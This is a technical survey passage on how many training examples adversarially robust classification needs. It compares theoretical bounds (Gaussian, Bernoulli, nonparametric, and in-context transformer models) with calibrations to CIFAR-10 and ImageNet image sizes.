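Dohmatob's result gives a rate for robust classification but doesn't show that it needs more examples than standard classification. Its claim to optimality relies on the case ε = 0, which is standard classification and has a known worst-case rate of √(d/n). No method can therefore improve the guarantee for all the budgets covered by more than logarithmic factors. The bound is also uninformative at the sample sizes where the √d gap appears. With d = 3,072 and the constant set to 1, it falls below 100% only at about 32,000 examples, while the sample-mean classifier in the earlier example needed 14 for a robust error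 of 1%.

### Decision boundaries of any shape

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, by Zhang, Peng and Yang, also drops the restriction to linear rules. Inputs lie in the unit cube, and the adversary can move each one by an L2 distance of at most ε. Let η(x) be the probability that input x has label +1. The most accurate classifier predicts +1 where η is at least 1/2, so its decision boundary lies where η crosses 1/2.

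The result depends on three main conditions:

- **Smoothness.** Each coordinate j has a smoothness βⱼ. If βⱼ is at most 1, moving a distance t along that coordinate changes η by at most a constant times t^βⱼ. Larger values also limit how fast the derivatives change.
- **Noise.** The probability that η(x) is within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α. A larger α means that fewer inputs have nearly random labels.
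- **Density.** The density of the inputs is bounded above, and bounded away from zero, everywhere in the cube.

There are also upper limits on α, since η cannot cross 1/2 inside the cube if α is too large for its smoothness.

The benchmark for excess risk here is the lowest standard error of any classifier, whereas Dan and colleagues use the lowest robust error and Dohmatob uses the lowest robust error of a linear rule. In the two-coordinate example with θ = (1, 1), σ = 1 and an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the lowest standard error is 7.9% and the lowest robust error is 24.0%. The oracle classifier attains the lowest robust error, so its excess risk is zero relative to that error but 16.1 percentage points relative to the lowest standard error.

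For fixed d, the minimax excess risk is of order

n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)) + A(ε),

where β̄ is the harmonic mean of the βⱼ. The first term is the usual rate for standard classification. With β̄ = α = 1 it is n^(−2/(2+d)), so halving it takes four times as many examples for d = 2 and 64 times as many for d = 10. At the Gaussian rate d/n, twice as many are enough for every d.

The attack term A(ε) does not depend on n. Let b be the smoothness of the roughest coordinate. If αb is below 1, A(ε) is of order ε^(b(1+α)/(b+1)). If αb is above 1, it is of order ε. If αb equals 1, it is of order ε when b is at most 1 and ε log(e/ε) when b is above 1. Making the other coordinates smoother improves the first term but not the attack term.

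The proof starts from the geometry of the boundary. Call an input exposed if the classifier gives both labels to points within distance ε of it. On an exposed input the adversary can always cause an error, and on any other input the attack changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues show that the excess risk lies between half and all of

standard excess risk + probability that an input is exposed.

The lower bound uses short intervals of width h on which η crosses 1/2 and moves about h^b away from it on either side. A classifier that gives such an interval a single label adds about h^b · h = h^(b+1) to its standard excess risk. A classifier that follows the crossing leaves inputs open to attack over a length of about ε. The loss on each interval is therefore at least of the order of the smaller of h^(b+1) and ε, which are equal at h = ε^(1/(b+1)). The noise condition allows about h^(αb−1) such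 intervals, and multiplying this number by ε gives A(ε).

With b = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the critical width is 0.1. About three intervals fit, each adding about 0.01 to the attack term, so the term is about 0.03, ignoring constants. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) studied an attack that depends on the true η but not on the learned classifier. Their attack term would be ε^(b(1+α)), or 0.001 here. Most of the attack term therefore comes from the adversary's ability to exploit the learned classifier's own boundary.

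The matching upper bound comes from a classifier that divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial in each. The cells should be no narrower than about ε^(1/(b+1)), which in the example is ten times the perturbation budget. With smaller cells, the classifier would follow small bends in the boundary and expose more inputs to attack.

Robustness can therefore conflict with standard accuracy. For d = 1, b = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = n^(−1/2), the best robust excess risk is of order n^(−3/8), but among classifiers that also achieve the best standard rate, it is of order n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, the second risk is larger by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 at a million examples.

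The best cell size depends on the smoothness, which a learner rarely knows. Zhang and colleagues choose the cell size by measuring robust error on held-out examples, and this preserves the minimax rate when αβ̄ is below d. On 569 breast cancer cases with three features, their method's test error averaged 6.4% over 17 attack sizes, compared with 6.8% for the better of two adversarially trained neural networks.

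This result does not show a gap in sample complexity either. A target error below the attack term may be unachievable with any amount of data, while one well above it takes the same order of examples as standard classification. The rate also does not show how quickly a learner approaches the best robust classifier once the attack term dominates, because the benchmark includes the unavoidable error from the attack.

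### Learning from examples in a prompt

Kumano returns to Gaussian data, but the learner is now a transformer that trains on T classification tasks and then receives N labelled examples of a new task in its prompt. Its parameters stay fixed, so it must learn the new task from the prompt alone. The prompt examples are clean, and the adversary alters only the input to be classified, within an L2 budget. The tasks' means and covariances differ only by a random rotation. The transformer can therefore learn the length of the mean and the noise levels from training, but not the directions in a new task.

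The transformers are linear, which means that they leave out the softmax step that normally turns attention scores into weights. "Optimal" means that the robust error on a new task approaches the lowest robust error of any classifier, even one that knows the task's distribution. For adversarially trained transformers, the excess risk is at most of order

1/√T + 1/N,

with constants that may depend on d. Increasing only T or only N does not bring the bound to zero.

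The proof follows the weights that the transformer applies to the new input.

1. The target is the oracle weights for an L2 budget, (Σ + τI)⁻¹θ.
2. A layer can multiply by the average of xxᵀ over the prompt. With a long prompt, L layers can therefore produce combinations of θ, Σθ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)θ.
3. The oracle weights are a combination of the first r of these vectors, where r is the number of different noise variances among the directions in which the mean has a component. A depth of r layers is therefore enough.
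4. With N prompt examples, the squared error in the weights is of order 1/N. The loss is flat at its minimum, so the excess risk is of this order too. Training on a finite number of tasks adds 1/√T.

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible adversarial loss. Kumano proves that gradient-based training reaches this minimum in a restricted case, with two layers, r at most 2 and only one trainable matrix. In a simulation with d = 100 and r = 10, an adversarially trained ten-layer transformer essentially reached the lowest robust error. A two-layer transformer came close, so r layers are sufficient but not always necessary.

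Even with unlimited tasks and prompt examples, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy whenever the budget is positive and r is at least 2. If r = 1, the same direction minimizes both standard and robust error. With θ = (1, 1), noise variances of 1 and 4 in the two coordinates, and an L2 budget of 0.5, τ is 0.875.

| Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), best without an attack | 13.2% | 25.6% |
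| (2.6, 1), best under attack | 13.6% | 25.1% |

The noisier coordinate receives more weight under attack, because spreading the weights lowers their L2 norm relative to the signal. The drop in standard accuracy was much larger in Kumano's experiments with six-layer softmax transformers on pairs of image classes. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.

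Unlike Dohmatob or Zhang and colleagues, Kumano proves a gap in sample complexity. Standard prediction needs one prompt example, while robust prediction needs on the order of √d. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow like d^(1/4), whereas Kumano keeps it constant, gives the mean a length of order √d, and sets a budget that removes all but a constant part of that length.

The sample-mean classifier shows where the √d comes from. With σ = 1 and a mean of length √d, the mean's component along the learned weights is shorter than the full mean by about √d/(2n) for large n. If an attack can cancel all but a constant amount of the mean's length, this loss is serious unless n is at least of order √d.

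For d = 10,000, the mean has length 100. An adversary with a budget of 99 can reduce that length to 1, so the lowest possible robust error is 15.9%. The sample-mean classifier's robust error is close to 100% after one example, 30.7% after 100 and 18.4% after 500. With a budget of 50, its robust error is close to zero after one example. At this noise level, the gap appears only when the adversary can nearly cancel the mean.

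The lower bound applies to linear transformers of any depth, which all classify the new input with a linear rule. Kumano considers a set of possible mean directions whose size grows exponentially in d, with each direction tilted from a common axis by an angle of order d^(−1/4). A transformer with low robust error would have to distinguish these directions, which takes order d information. Each example provides at most order √d, so the prompt must contain at least order √d examples. Averaging also needs order √d examples, so the upper and lower bounds match, without the logarithmic factor that appears under an L-infinity budget.

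## Which premises produce the gap

Schmidt and colleagues derive the √d gap from a model with Gaussian inputs, noise of order d^(1/4), fully labeled training data and an attack bounded in each coordinate. Changing these premises one at a time shows which ones the gap depends on.

The earlier estimates for the sample-mean classifier give the size of the gap at different noise levels. On an unchanged input, the errors in the weights add noise of about σ²√(d/n) to the score, which stays below the signal d once n exceeds σ⁴/d. Under attack, n has to be of order ε²σ². Dividing the second sample size by the first gives

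robust examples / standard examples ≈ ε²d/σ² = (ε√d/σ)².

This holds when σ is at least d^(1/4), because below that level one example is enough for accurate classification. Changing every coordinate by ε gives an attack of L2 length ε√d, so the ratio is (ε√d/σ)², the square of the attack's length measured in units of the noise σ.

### A harder ordinary task

In the version of the model by Carmon and colleagues, σ² = √(d·n₀). Then σ⁴/d equals n₀, so ordinary learning needs on the order of n₀ examples instead of one, and the ratio becomes ε²√(d/n₀). As before, n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀) examples are enough for the sample-mean classifier, provided that ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds a constant. Corollary 23 of Schmidt and colleagues shows that, at this noise level, no method can reach a low robust error with at most n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀)/(8 log d) examples. For a clear gap, d has to be much larger than n₀/ε⁴, which is 16n₀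 at ε = 0.5 and 10,000n₀ at ε = 0.1.

The table uses d = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and a mean with coordinates of ±1. The last two columns give the number of examples the sample-mean classifier needs to bring each kind of error within five percentage points of its lowest possible value, calculated from the error formulas for linear rules.

| n₀ | Noise σ | √(d/n₀) | ε²√(d/n₀) | Examples, standard error | Examples, robust error |
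|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 25 | 3 | 48 |
| 100 | 32 | 10 | 2.5 | about 370 | about 2,100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | about 19,000 | about 16,000 |

The gap shrinks from a factor of 16 to a factor of about 6 and then disappears. When n₀ = d, the noise vector is as long as the mean vector, and a learner needs on the order of d examples for either standard or robust classification. The lower bound does not prove a gap in any of the three rows, because 8 log d is about 74 and the factor ε²√(d/n₀) is at most 25.

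In the last row, robust classification is still harder in that the lowest possible robust error is 30.9%, compared with 15.9% for standard error, and more data cannot change either figure. If the target for both errors is one third, the sample-mean classifier needs about 2,300 examples for standard error and about 33,000 for robust error. Most of this difference arises because one third is only just above the lowest possible robust error.

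The gap does not depend on equal class sizes. Carmon and colleagues note that their upper bounds hold for any mix of labels, since yx has the same distribution in both classes. In the lower bound, the 1/2 becomes the share of the rarer class, which is the error of a rule that always predicts the more common label.

### The norm of the attack

The proof of the lower bound uses the L-infinity norm only once, when it asks whether the posterior mean m fits within the budget. For an L2 budget, the question is whether the length of m fits. Write the budget as ε√d, so that ε is now its share of the length of θ. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives

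expected robust error ≥ ½ · P( √(n/(σ² + n)) · ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε√d ),

where v is again a vector of d independent standard Gaussian variables. The length of v exceeds 2√d with probability at most e^(−d/2). If n is at most ε²σ²/4, the square root is at most ε/2, so every method has an expected robust error of at least (1 − e^(−d/2))/2. At σ = d^(1/4), this covers up to ε²√d/4 examples, which is the same order as before but without the logarithm.

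The logarithm appears under an L-infinity budget because the largest of the d coordinates of m has to fit, and it is about √(2 log d) times the typical size. Under an L2 budget only the total length counts, and ‖v‖₂ hardly varies around √d. For large d, the lower bound therefore stays close to 1/2 until n reaches

n = ε²σ²/(1 − ε²).

For the sample-mean classifier, w·θ/‖w‖₂ is about √d/√(1 + σ²/n), and the attack subtracts ε√d. The difference becomes positive, and the classifier begins to work, at exactly this n, so the upper and lower bounds agree even in the constant.

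The result is very different with a constant L2 budget. With d = 10,000, σ = 10 and a budget of 0.5, the lower bound stays near 1/2 only for n below about 0.0025, so it rules out nothing. The attack lowers the argument of Q by 0.5/10 = 0.05. After one example, the sample-mean classifier has a standard error of 16.0% and a robust error of 17.2%.

The table shows what happens between these extremes, for the same d and σ and a mean of length 100.

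| L2 budget | Examples for a robust error below 50% | Examples for a robust error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 13 |
| 25 | 7 | 31 |
| 50 | 34 | 116 |
| 70 | 97 | about 670 |

The gap appears once the budget exceeds the noise level, which is 10 here, and grows with the square of the budget. It reaches order √d when the budget is a fixed fraction of the distance between the classes.

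In this example, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 allows a total change of length 50, while the mean has length 100. An adversary with an L2 budget of 50 can make all the same changes and others, so the learner needs more examples against it (116, compared with about 70 for a mean with coordinates of ±1). The norm therefore affects the constants and the logarithm, but the gap itself comes from a budget comparable to the separation between the classes.

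The threshold ε²σ²/(1 − ε²) also explains Kumano's gap at constant noise, where the adversary can cancel almost all of the mean. If σ = 1 and the budget is √d − c for a constant c, then 1 − ε² is about 2c/√d and the threshold is about √d/(2c), or about 50 examples when d = 10,000 and c = 1.

The relation between budget and separation also matters for data without Gaussian noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' lower bound of order d/n for separated classes holds for every Lp norm with p above 1, including L2 and L-infinity. If a margin γ remains after the attack, the robust error of their algorithm is of order (Δ/γ)²/n, where Δ is the diameter of the data, so the guarantee weakens as a larger budget shrinks γ.

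### Labels

The extra examples do not need labels. Carmon and colleagues use self-training, in which a first classifier labels new inputs and a second one learns from the results. The first classifier, the sample-mean rule from n₀ labelled examples, labels at least two thirds of inputs correctly. The second multiplies each unlabelled input by its guessed label and uses the average of the products as its weights. Correct guesses add θ to the sum and wrong ones subtract it, so the average keeps a fixed share of θ. Its noise shrinks as inputs are added, so its direction approaches that of θ. With n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(d/n₀) times as many unlabelled inputs, the expected robust error is at most 0.1%, again if ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds a constant. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues independently found the same for n₀ = 1 in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019).

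The factor of 288 is 72 times the 4 in the labelled case, mostly because the proof uses conservative bounds. It allows for only a sixth of θ surviving in the average, which multiplies the number of inputs by 36, and a loose bound on the noise doubles it. When d = 10,000, σ = 10, ε = 0.5 and the coordinates are ±1, the labels guessed from one labelled example are wrong for about 16% of the inputs, so the average contains 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 68% of θ. A robust error of 1% then takes about 150 unlabelled inputs, compared with about 70 labelled ones. Uesato and colleagues prove that 256ε²√d unlabelled inputs are enough at the lower noise level d^(1/4)/32, for budgets between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. This is four times the labelled number in Corollary 22.

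The guessed labels depend on the noise in the inputs. The first classifier tends to output +1 when the noise points along its weights, so this part of the noise does not average out, but it affects only one direction out of d. In the example, the leftover error has length about 5, while the surviving part of θ has length 68.

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to the total number of inputs, labelled and unlabelled, because a learner with labels for all of them could ignore most of the labels and run self-training. The learner needs more information about the direction of θ, which inputs provide with or without labels. At least one label is still necessary, because θ and −θ produce the same distribution of unlabelled inputs.

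Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, separate these two tasks completely. Their method finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, then uses one labelled example to choose its sign. They prove that on the order of d unlabelled inputs are enough for the method to achieve a robust error of 1% for budgets up to 1/2. The method needs more unlabelled inputs than self-training does, but it doesn't have to guess their labels.

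They also give a reason why unlabelled data can help outside the Gaussian model. An attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction or if the prediction was already wrong, so

robust error ≤ P(some allowed change alters the prediction) + standard error.

The first term does not involve the true labels, so a learner can estimate it from inputs alone. The inequality does not guarantee that one classifier can make both terms small. For a constant classifier, for example, the first term is zero but the standard error is 1/2.

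Unlabelled data from other sources are less useful. Carmon and colleagues consider a collection in which only a share α of the inputs comes from the two classes and the rest are noise around the origin. The irrelevant inputs dilute θ in the average without reducing the noise, so their guarantee requires 1/α² times as many inputs. If half are irrelevant, the guarantee requires four times as many inputs in total and twice as many relevant ones. They show that self-training cannot avoid this increase, at least for some values of θ.

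*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* proves that a constant number of labels and on the order of ε²√d·log d unlabelled inputs are still enough when the unlabelled classes have slightly different means from the labelled ones. Each mean may shift by a constant fraction, at most a quarter, of the distance between the two unlabelled classes.

### Binary features

In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues replace Gaussian noise with random sign flips. The mean direction θ is now a list of d signs, each +1 or −1, and the label y is again +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each coordinate of the input is then

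- yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ,
- −yθᵢ with probability 1/2 − τ,

independently of the others. The number τ, which has no connection with the earlier uses of the letter, measures how much a coordinate reveals about the label. They call this the Bernoulli model. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with mostly black or white pixels, suggested it to them, and rounding the pixels helped their networks there.

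For d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate agrees with yθᵢ 60% of the time. The average of yxᵢ is 2τθᵢ, or ±0.2, and the noise around it has a standard deviation close to 1. Dividing by 0.2 gives a signal of size 1 with noise of about 5, as in an earlier Gaussian example. A budget of ε = 0.1 in the Bernoulli model therefore becomes 0.5 on this scale.

One example is again enough for accuracy when τ is at least of order d^(−1/4). With w = yx from a single example, each product wᵢxᵢ on a new input agrees with the new label with probability 1/2 + 2τ², or 52%. The score averages 4τ²d = 400 with a standard deviation of 100, so the standard classification error is Q(4), about 0.003%.

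Linear rules need many more examples for robustness. Suppose that θ is a random list of signs, ε is below 3τ and γ lies between 0 and 1/2. In the detailed version of their Theorem 9, every method that produces a linear rule has an expected robust error of at least 1/2 − γ if

n ≤ ε²γ² / (5000 τ⁴ log(4d/γ)).

For τ of order d^(−1/4) and ε of order τ, the right-hand side is of order √d/log d. The main text gives the bound as ε²d/log d, which looks larger than the Gaussian ε²√d/log d only because ε is on a different scale. The constant is again very small. With τ = d^(−1/4), γ = 1/4 and ε just below 3τ, the bound reaches one example only when d is about 60 billion.

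The proof follows what the learner can know about each sign θᵢ.

1. Each example multiplies the odds that θᵢ is +1 by (1 + 2τ)/(1 − 2τ) or by its inverse. The learner starts from even odds, so after a few examples they are still close to even.
2. The expected value of θᵢ given the data is therefore small. With high probability, it is at most of order τ√(n log d) in every coordinate.
3. The expected score of a linear rule is 2τ times the expected value of w·θ, so it is at most of order τ²√(n log d) · ‖w‖₁.
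4. The attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁. If n is below the bound, the attack is much larger than the expected score, and a version of Markov's inequality shows that the rule fails on almost half of the inputs or more.

In the example, one training point gives odds of 60 to 40 for each sign, and the expected value of θᵢ is ±0.2. The expected score of any linear rule is then at most 0.2 × 0.2 × ‖w‖₁ = 0.04‖w‖₁. An attack with ε = 0.1 subtracts 0.1‖w‖₁, so the average score after the attack is negative for any weights the learner chooses.

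A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, according to its sign, avoids the problem. The original coordinates are all +1 or −1, and a change smaller than 1 cannot alter their signs, so rounding recovers the original input. The robust error therefore equals the standard error for every ε below 1 (Theorem 10). A single example is enough because the remaining task is ordinary classification.

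The table compares four rules for d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1.

| Rule | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.1 | Robust error, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, from one example | 0.003% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| Linear, average of ten examples | effectively 0% | 0.2% | above 99.9% |
| Linear, with w = θ | effectively 0% | effectively 0% | above 99.9% |
| Rounding, then the rule from one example | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

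At ε = 0.25, a linear rule with w = θ is not robust even though it uses the exact θ, because its average score is 2τd = 2,000 and the attack subtracts 2,500. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every linear rule has a robust error of at least 1/6 when ε is above 3τ. The rounding step therefore reduces the number of examples needed when ε is small and makes robustness possible when ε is larger.

The Gaussian lower bound does not carry over to the Bernoulli model because its adversary hides the label by shifting both classes to the same centre. In the Bernoulli model, a shift by a small vector m leaves each coordinate of one class at ±1 − mᵢ and of the other at ±1 + mᵢ, so a classifier can still recover the original values. Two different inputs always differ by 2 in at least one coordinate, so the adversary cannot make them identical when ε < 1. At ε = 1 it can move every input to the origin,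 and no classifier can have robust accuracy above 1/2.

Rounding gives no such protection against Gaussian noise, which puts many coordinates close to zero. With σ = 10 and a mean of ±1, the sign of a coordinate agrees with yθᵢ 54% of the time. About 2% of coordinates agree by a margin of less than 0.5, and an adversary with ε = 0.5 can reverse all of them, lowering agreement to 52%. This halves the advantage over chance, just as the attack halves the signal without rounding.

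The features need not be exactly binary. If each coordinate of a Bernoulli input also had Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, an attack with ε = 0.5 could reverse a coordinate's sign only when the noise had moved it more than 0.5 towards zero. This happens for about one coordinate in 3.5 million. Rounding works whenever the values leave an empty region around zero too wide for the adversary to cross.

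## What the bounds say at the size of real images

Whether the √d gap matters for images depends partly on the constants in the theorems. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. ImageNet photographs are larger and are commonly cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, so d = 150,528.

### The published constants

Schmidt and colleagues guarantee robustness with 64ε²√d examples for noise up to σ = d^(1/4)/32. Their lower bound, ε²σ²/(8 log d), holds at every noise level. At the highest noise the guarantee allows, and with ε = 1/4, the lower bound becomes

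(1/16) · (√d/1,024) / (8 log d) = √d / (131,072 log d).

This number has to reach 1 to rule out learning from a single example, and it does so when √d is at least 131,072 log d. The two sides are roughly equal at d = 1.6 × 10¹³, where √d is 4.00 million and 131,072 log d is 3.99 million. A square colour image with that many values would be about 2.3 million pixels on each side.

| ε = 1/4, σ = d^(1/4)/32 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet crop |
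|---|---|---|
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| log d | 8.03 | 11.92 |
| Lower bound on examples | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Examples that guarantee robustness | 222 | 1,552 |

At both image sizes, robust classification at this noise level actually needs only one example. The noise is σ = 0.23 for CIFAR-10 and 0.62 for ImageNet, so the weights learned from one example have a cosine with the true mean of about 0.97 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.85 for ImageNet. Withstanding the attack on a typical input requires a cosine of only 1/4.

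The noise is also much too low for photographs. If every coordinate of the mean were ±1 and σ were 0.23, a classifier could identify the class from one colour channel of one pixel with an error rate below one in 100,000.

More noise raises the lower bound. At σ = d^(1/4), the bound reaches one example at about 3.8 million coordinates for ε = 1/4 and at about 145,000 for ε = 1/2. An ImageNet crop has slightly more than 145,000 coordinates, so its bound at ε = 1/2 is 1.02 examples. For CIFAR-10, the bound at the same ε is 0.22.

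Pixel budgets seem to make the problem easier still. Carmon and colleagues attack CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, 4/255 is common. Suppose that these numbers were already in signal units:

- For CIFAR-10, 8/255 is 0.0314. The guarantee needs only one example for budgets up to d^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.0336, so one example is enough.
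- For ImageNet, 4/255 is 0.0157 and d^(−1/4)/4 is 0.0127. The other case of the guarantee applies and gives 64 × 0.0157² × 388 ≈ 6.1, or seven whole examples. These seven are a product of the loose proof, since a cosine of 0.85 is again enough.

On this reading, the theorems show no gap for either data set.

### Loose constants or no effect

The lower bound can be uninformative either because its constants are loose or because robustness needs no extra examples. The exact formulas for linear rules can distinguish the two cases. In the earlier example, d = 3,072, every coordinate of the mean is 1, and the noise is σ = 4.83. Then √d/(σ√(1 + σ²)) is 55.4/23.8 = 2.33, so the sample-mean classifier has a standard classification error of 1% after one example.

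After n examples, each weight is 1 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 4.83/√n. Let m be the average absolute value of such a weight. The robust error is then close to

Q( √d · (1 − εm) / (σ√(1 + s²)) ).

For five examples, s is 2.16 and m is 1.90. With ε = 0.25, the numerator is 55.4 × 0.524 = 29.0 and the denominator is 4.83 × 2.38 = 11.5. The result is Q(2.53), or 0.6%.

| Examples n | m | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
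|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.94 | 49% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 2.84 | 18% | 91% |
| 4 | 2.09 | 1.8% | 58% |
| 5 | 1.90 | 0.6% | 41% |
| 10 | 1.47 | below 0.01% | 4.8% |
| 14 | 1.32 | below 0.01% | 0.9% |

Five examples are enough for a robust error of 1% at ε = 0.25, compared with the 14 found earlier for ε = 0.5. At this noise level, the lower bound for ε = 0.5 is 0.09 examples, which is too small to show that a larger ε requires more examples.

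The gap remains even with the best possible learning method. The corrected formula from *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* gives the least possible error when the coordinates of θ come from N(0, 1). With the same d and σ, the best method has a robust error after one example of about 25% at ε = 0.25 and about 45% at ε = 0.5. To reach 1%, it needs four examples at ε = 0.25 and nine at ε = 0.5. Averaging needs five and 14, both for these means and for the flat mean.

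The same calibration for an ImageNet crop gives σ = 12.9.

| d | σ | Examples for 1% standard error | Examples for 1% robust error, ε = 0.25 | Examples for 1% robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4.83 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| 150,528 | 12.9 | 1 | 14 | 50 |

Between the two rows, √d grows by a factor of 7, but the numbers of examples grow only by factors of about 3 and 4. The number needed to bring the robust error below 1/2 grows roughly in proportion to √d, from 5 to 32 at ε = 0.5. Reducing the error further to 1% takes another 9 examples at the smaller size and 18 at the larger one, so the total grows more slowly than √d.

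At the size of real images, the gap is therefore a factor of 5 to 50, but the numbers of examples involved are small. The gap also depends on ε being a sizeable fraction of the signal, so the next step is to convert 8/255 to signal units.

### From pixel values to signal units

Applying the model to real images requires dividing the perturbation budget, given in pixel values, by the size of the class signal in a pixel.

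Suppose a pixel averages 0.52 in one class and 0.46 in the other. Subtracting the midpoint, 0.49, leaves averages of +0.03 and −0.03, so the signal in that pixel is 0.03. An adversary with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can change the pixel by slightly more than the signal, which is enough to make the two averages equal.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so half the difference between two class averages is at most 0.5. This makes 8/255 at least 0.063 signal units for any pair of image classes. The published guarantee needs only one example up to 0.034 signal units, so 8/255 is above that range. For 8/255 to be 0.031 signal units, the class averages would have to be about +1 and −1, which are further apart than pixel values allow.

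In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) scaled 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images of airplanes and automobiles to length 1 and found that half the difference between the two class means had length 0.06. Undoing the scaling requires the typical length of an unscaled image, which can be calculated from the average and standard deviation of the pixel values. A post on the fast.ai forum, *Error in calculating mean and standard deviation of channels of image*, lists CIFAR-10 averages of 0.491, 0.482 and 0.447 for the three colour channels, with standard deviations of 0.247, 0.243 and 0.262.

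1. The average squared pixel value is the squared mean plus the variance. For the three channels this is 0.302, 0.292 and 0.268, with an average of 0.287. The typical pixel value, in the root-mean-square sense, is √0.287 = 0.536.
2. A typical image has length 0.536 × √3,072 = 29.7.
3. Half the difference between the class means therefore has length 0.06 × 29.7 = 1.78 in pixel values.
4. Spread over 3,072 coordinates, this is 1.78/55.4 = 0.032 per coordinate, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
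5. The budget is 0.0314/0.0322 = 0.98 signal units.

The usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is about as large as the typical class signal in a pixel. The published length of 0.06 is rounded, and the rounding alone means the ratio between budget and signal could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.06.

The scaling adds a larger uncertainty, because giving every image the same length removes differences in overall brightness. Airplanes often appear against a bright sky, so the unscaled class means may be further apart. If they were twice as far apart, 8/255 would be 0.49 signal units.

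The robustness measurements of Fawzi and colleagues offer a rough check. The smallest change to an image that changed the output of their linear support vector machine had an average L2 length of 0.04 on the scaled images. Moving every coordinate by 8/255 is a change of length 1.74 in pixel values, or 0.059 after scaling. If the classifier's weights vary like Gaussian draws, this change is about 80% as effective as the best L2 change of the same length, so it is equivalent to a best L2 change of length 0.047, which is more than the 0.04 needed on average.

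### Which regime the images fall into

The noise σ must also be expressed in signal units. The average variance over the three channels gives a standard deviation of 0.251, so σ = 0.251/0.0322 = 7.8. This slightly overstates the noise within a class because the variance also includes differences between classes and between positions in the image.

The value 7.8 happens to be close to d^(1/4), or 7.4, the noise level at which the theory predicts the widest gap. If the noise were independent across coordinates and the class signal varied like a Gaussian sample, the sample-mean classifier would need three examples for a standard error of 10% and about 700 for a robust error of 10%.

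But the same assumptions imply that a linear rule could separate airplanes from automobiles almost perfectly, with a standard error of Q(55.4/7.8) = Q(7.1), or less than one in a trillion. Fawzi and colleagues report errors of 14.5% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones. With all ten classes, *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a classifier based on the mean training images labels only 28.69% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

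The assumption of independent noise is the likely cause. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and a sum over 3,072 coordinates is much noisier than it would be if pixels with the same variances were independent.

A more realistic σ reproduces the error of linear rules. The best linear rule probably has an error between the 14.5% on training images and the 21.3% on new ones. An error of 14.5% is Q(1.06), which gives σ = 55.4/1.06 ≈ 52, and an error of 21.3% is Q(0.80), which gives σ ≈ 70. The table compares these two values of σ with the one from single pixels, at ε = 0.98. In the last column, the coordinates of the mean vary like a Gaussian sample, so some are too large for the adversary to erase.

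| Source of the noise estimate | σ | Lowest standard error | Lowest robust error, flat mean | Lowest robust error, uneven mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of single pixels | 7.8 | effectively 0% | 43% | 0.2% |
| Linear error of 14.5% | 52 | 14.5% | 49% | 34% |
| Linear error of 21.3% | 70 | 21.3% | 49% | 38% |

The budget of 8/255 therefore falls into three regimes, depending on how one reads the numbers. Taken directly as signal units, it produces no gap. After conversion, with noise from single pixels and an uneven mean, it produces a very large gap. With noise that matches the performance of linear rules, no linear rule is robust at any sample size.

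The evidence favours the last reading, because under the others, linear classifiers would do far better on this pair than any that have been found. It also holds if the class means are really twice as far apart, at 0.49 signal units, because the lowest robust error is still between 24% and 34% when σ is refitted to the same linear errors. The calculation assumes equal noise in every direction, so correlated noise would change the exact figures.

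In the two-Gaussian model, the best possible classifier is linear, so the table would apply to every method. For real images, the table limits only linear rules. In 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest L-infinity distance between two images of different classes is 0.27, according to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). To make two such images identical, the adversary would need a budget of at least half that distance, 0.135, which is more than four times 8/255. Some non-linear rule therefore labels all of these images correctly under every allowed change.

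*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* reports the same kind of separation for 2,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. This does not show whether a learner could find such a rule from a training set, or whether the rule would work on new images. The margin also varies between data sets. For a collection of traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.07, slightly more than the 0.063 that an adversary with a budget of 8/255 can close by moving both images.

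### A harder ordinary task

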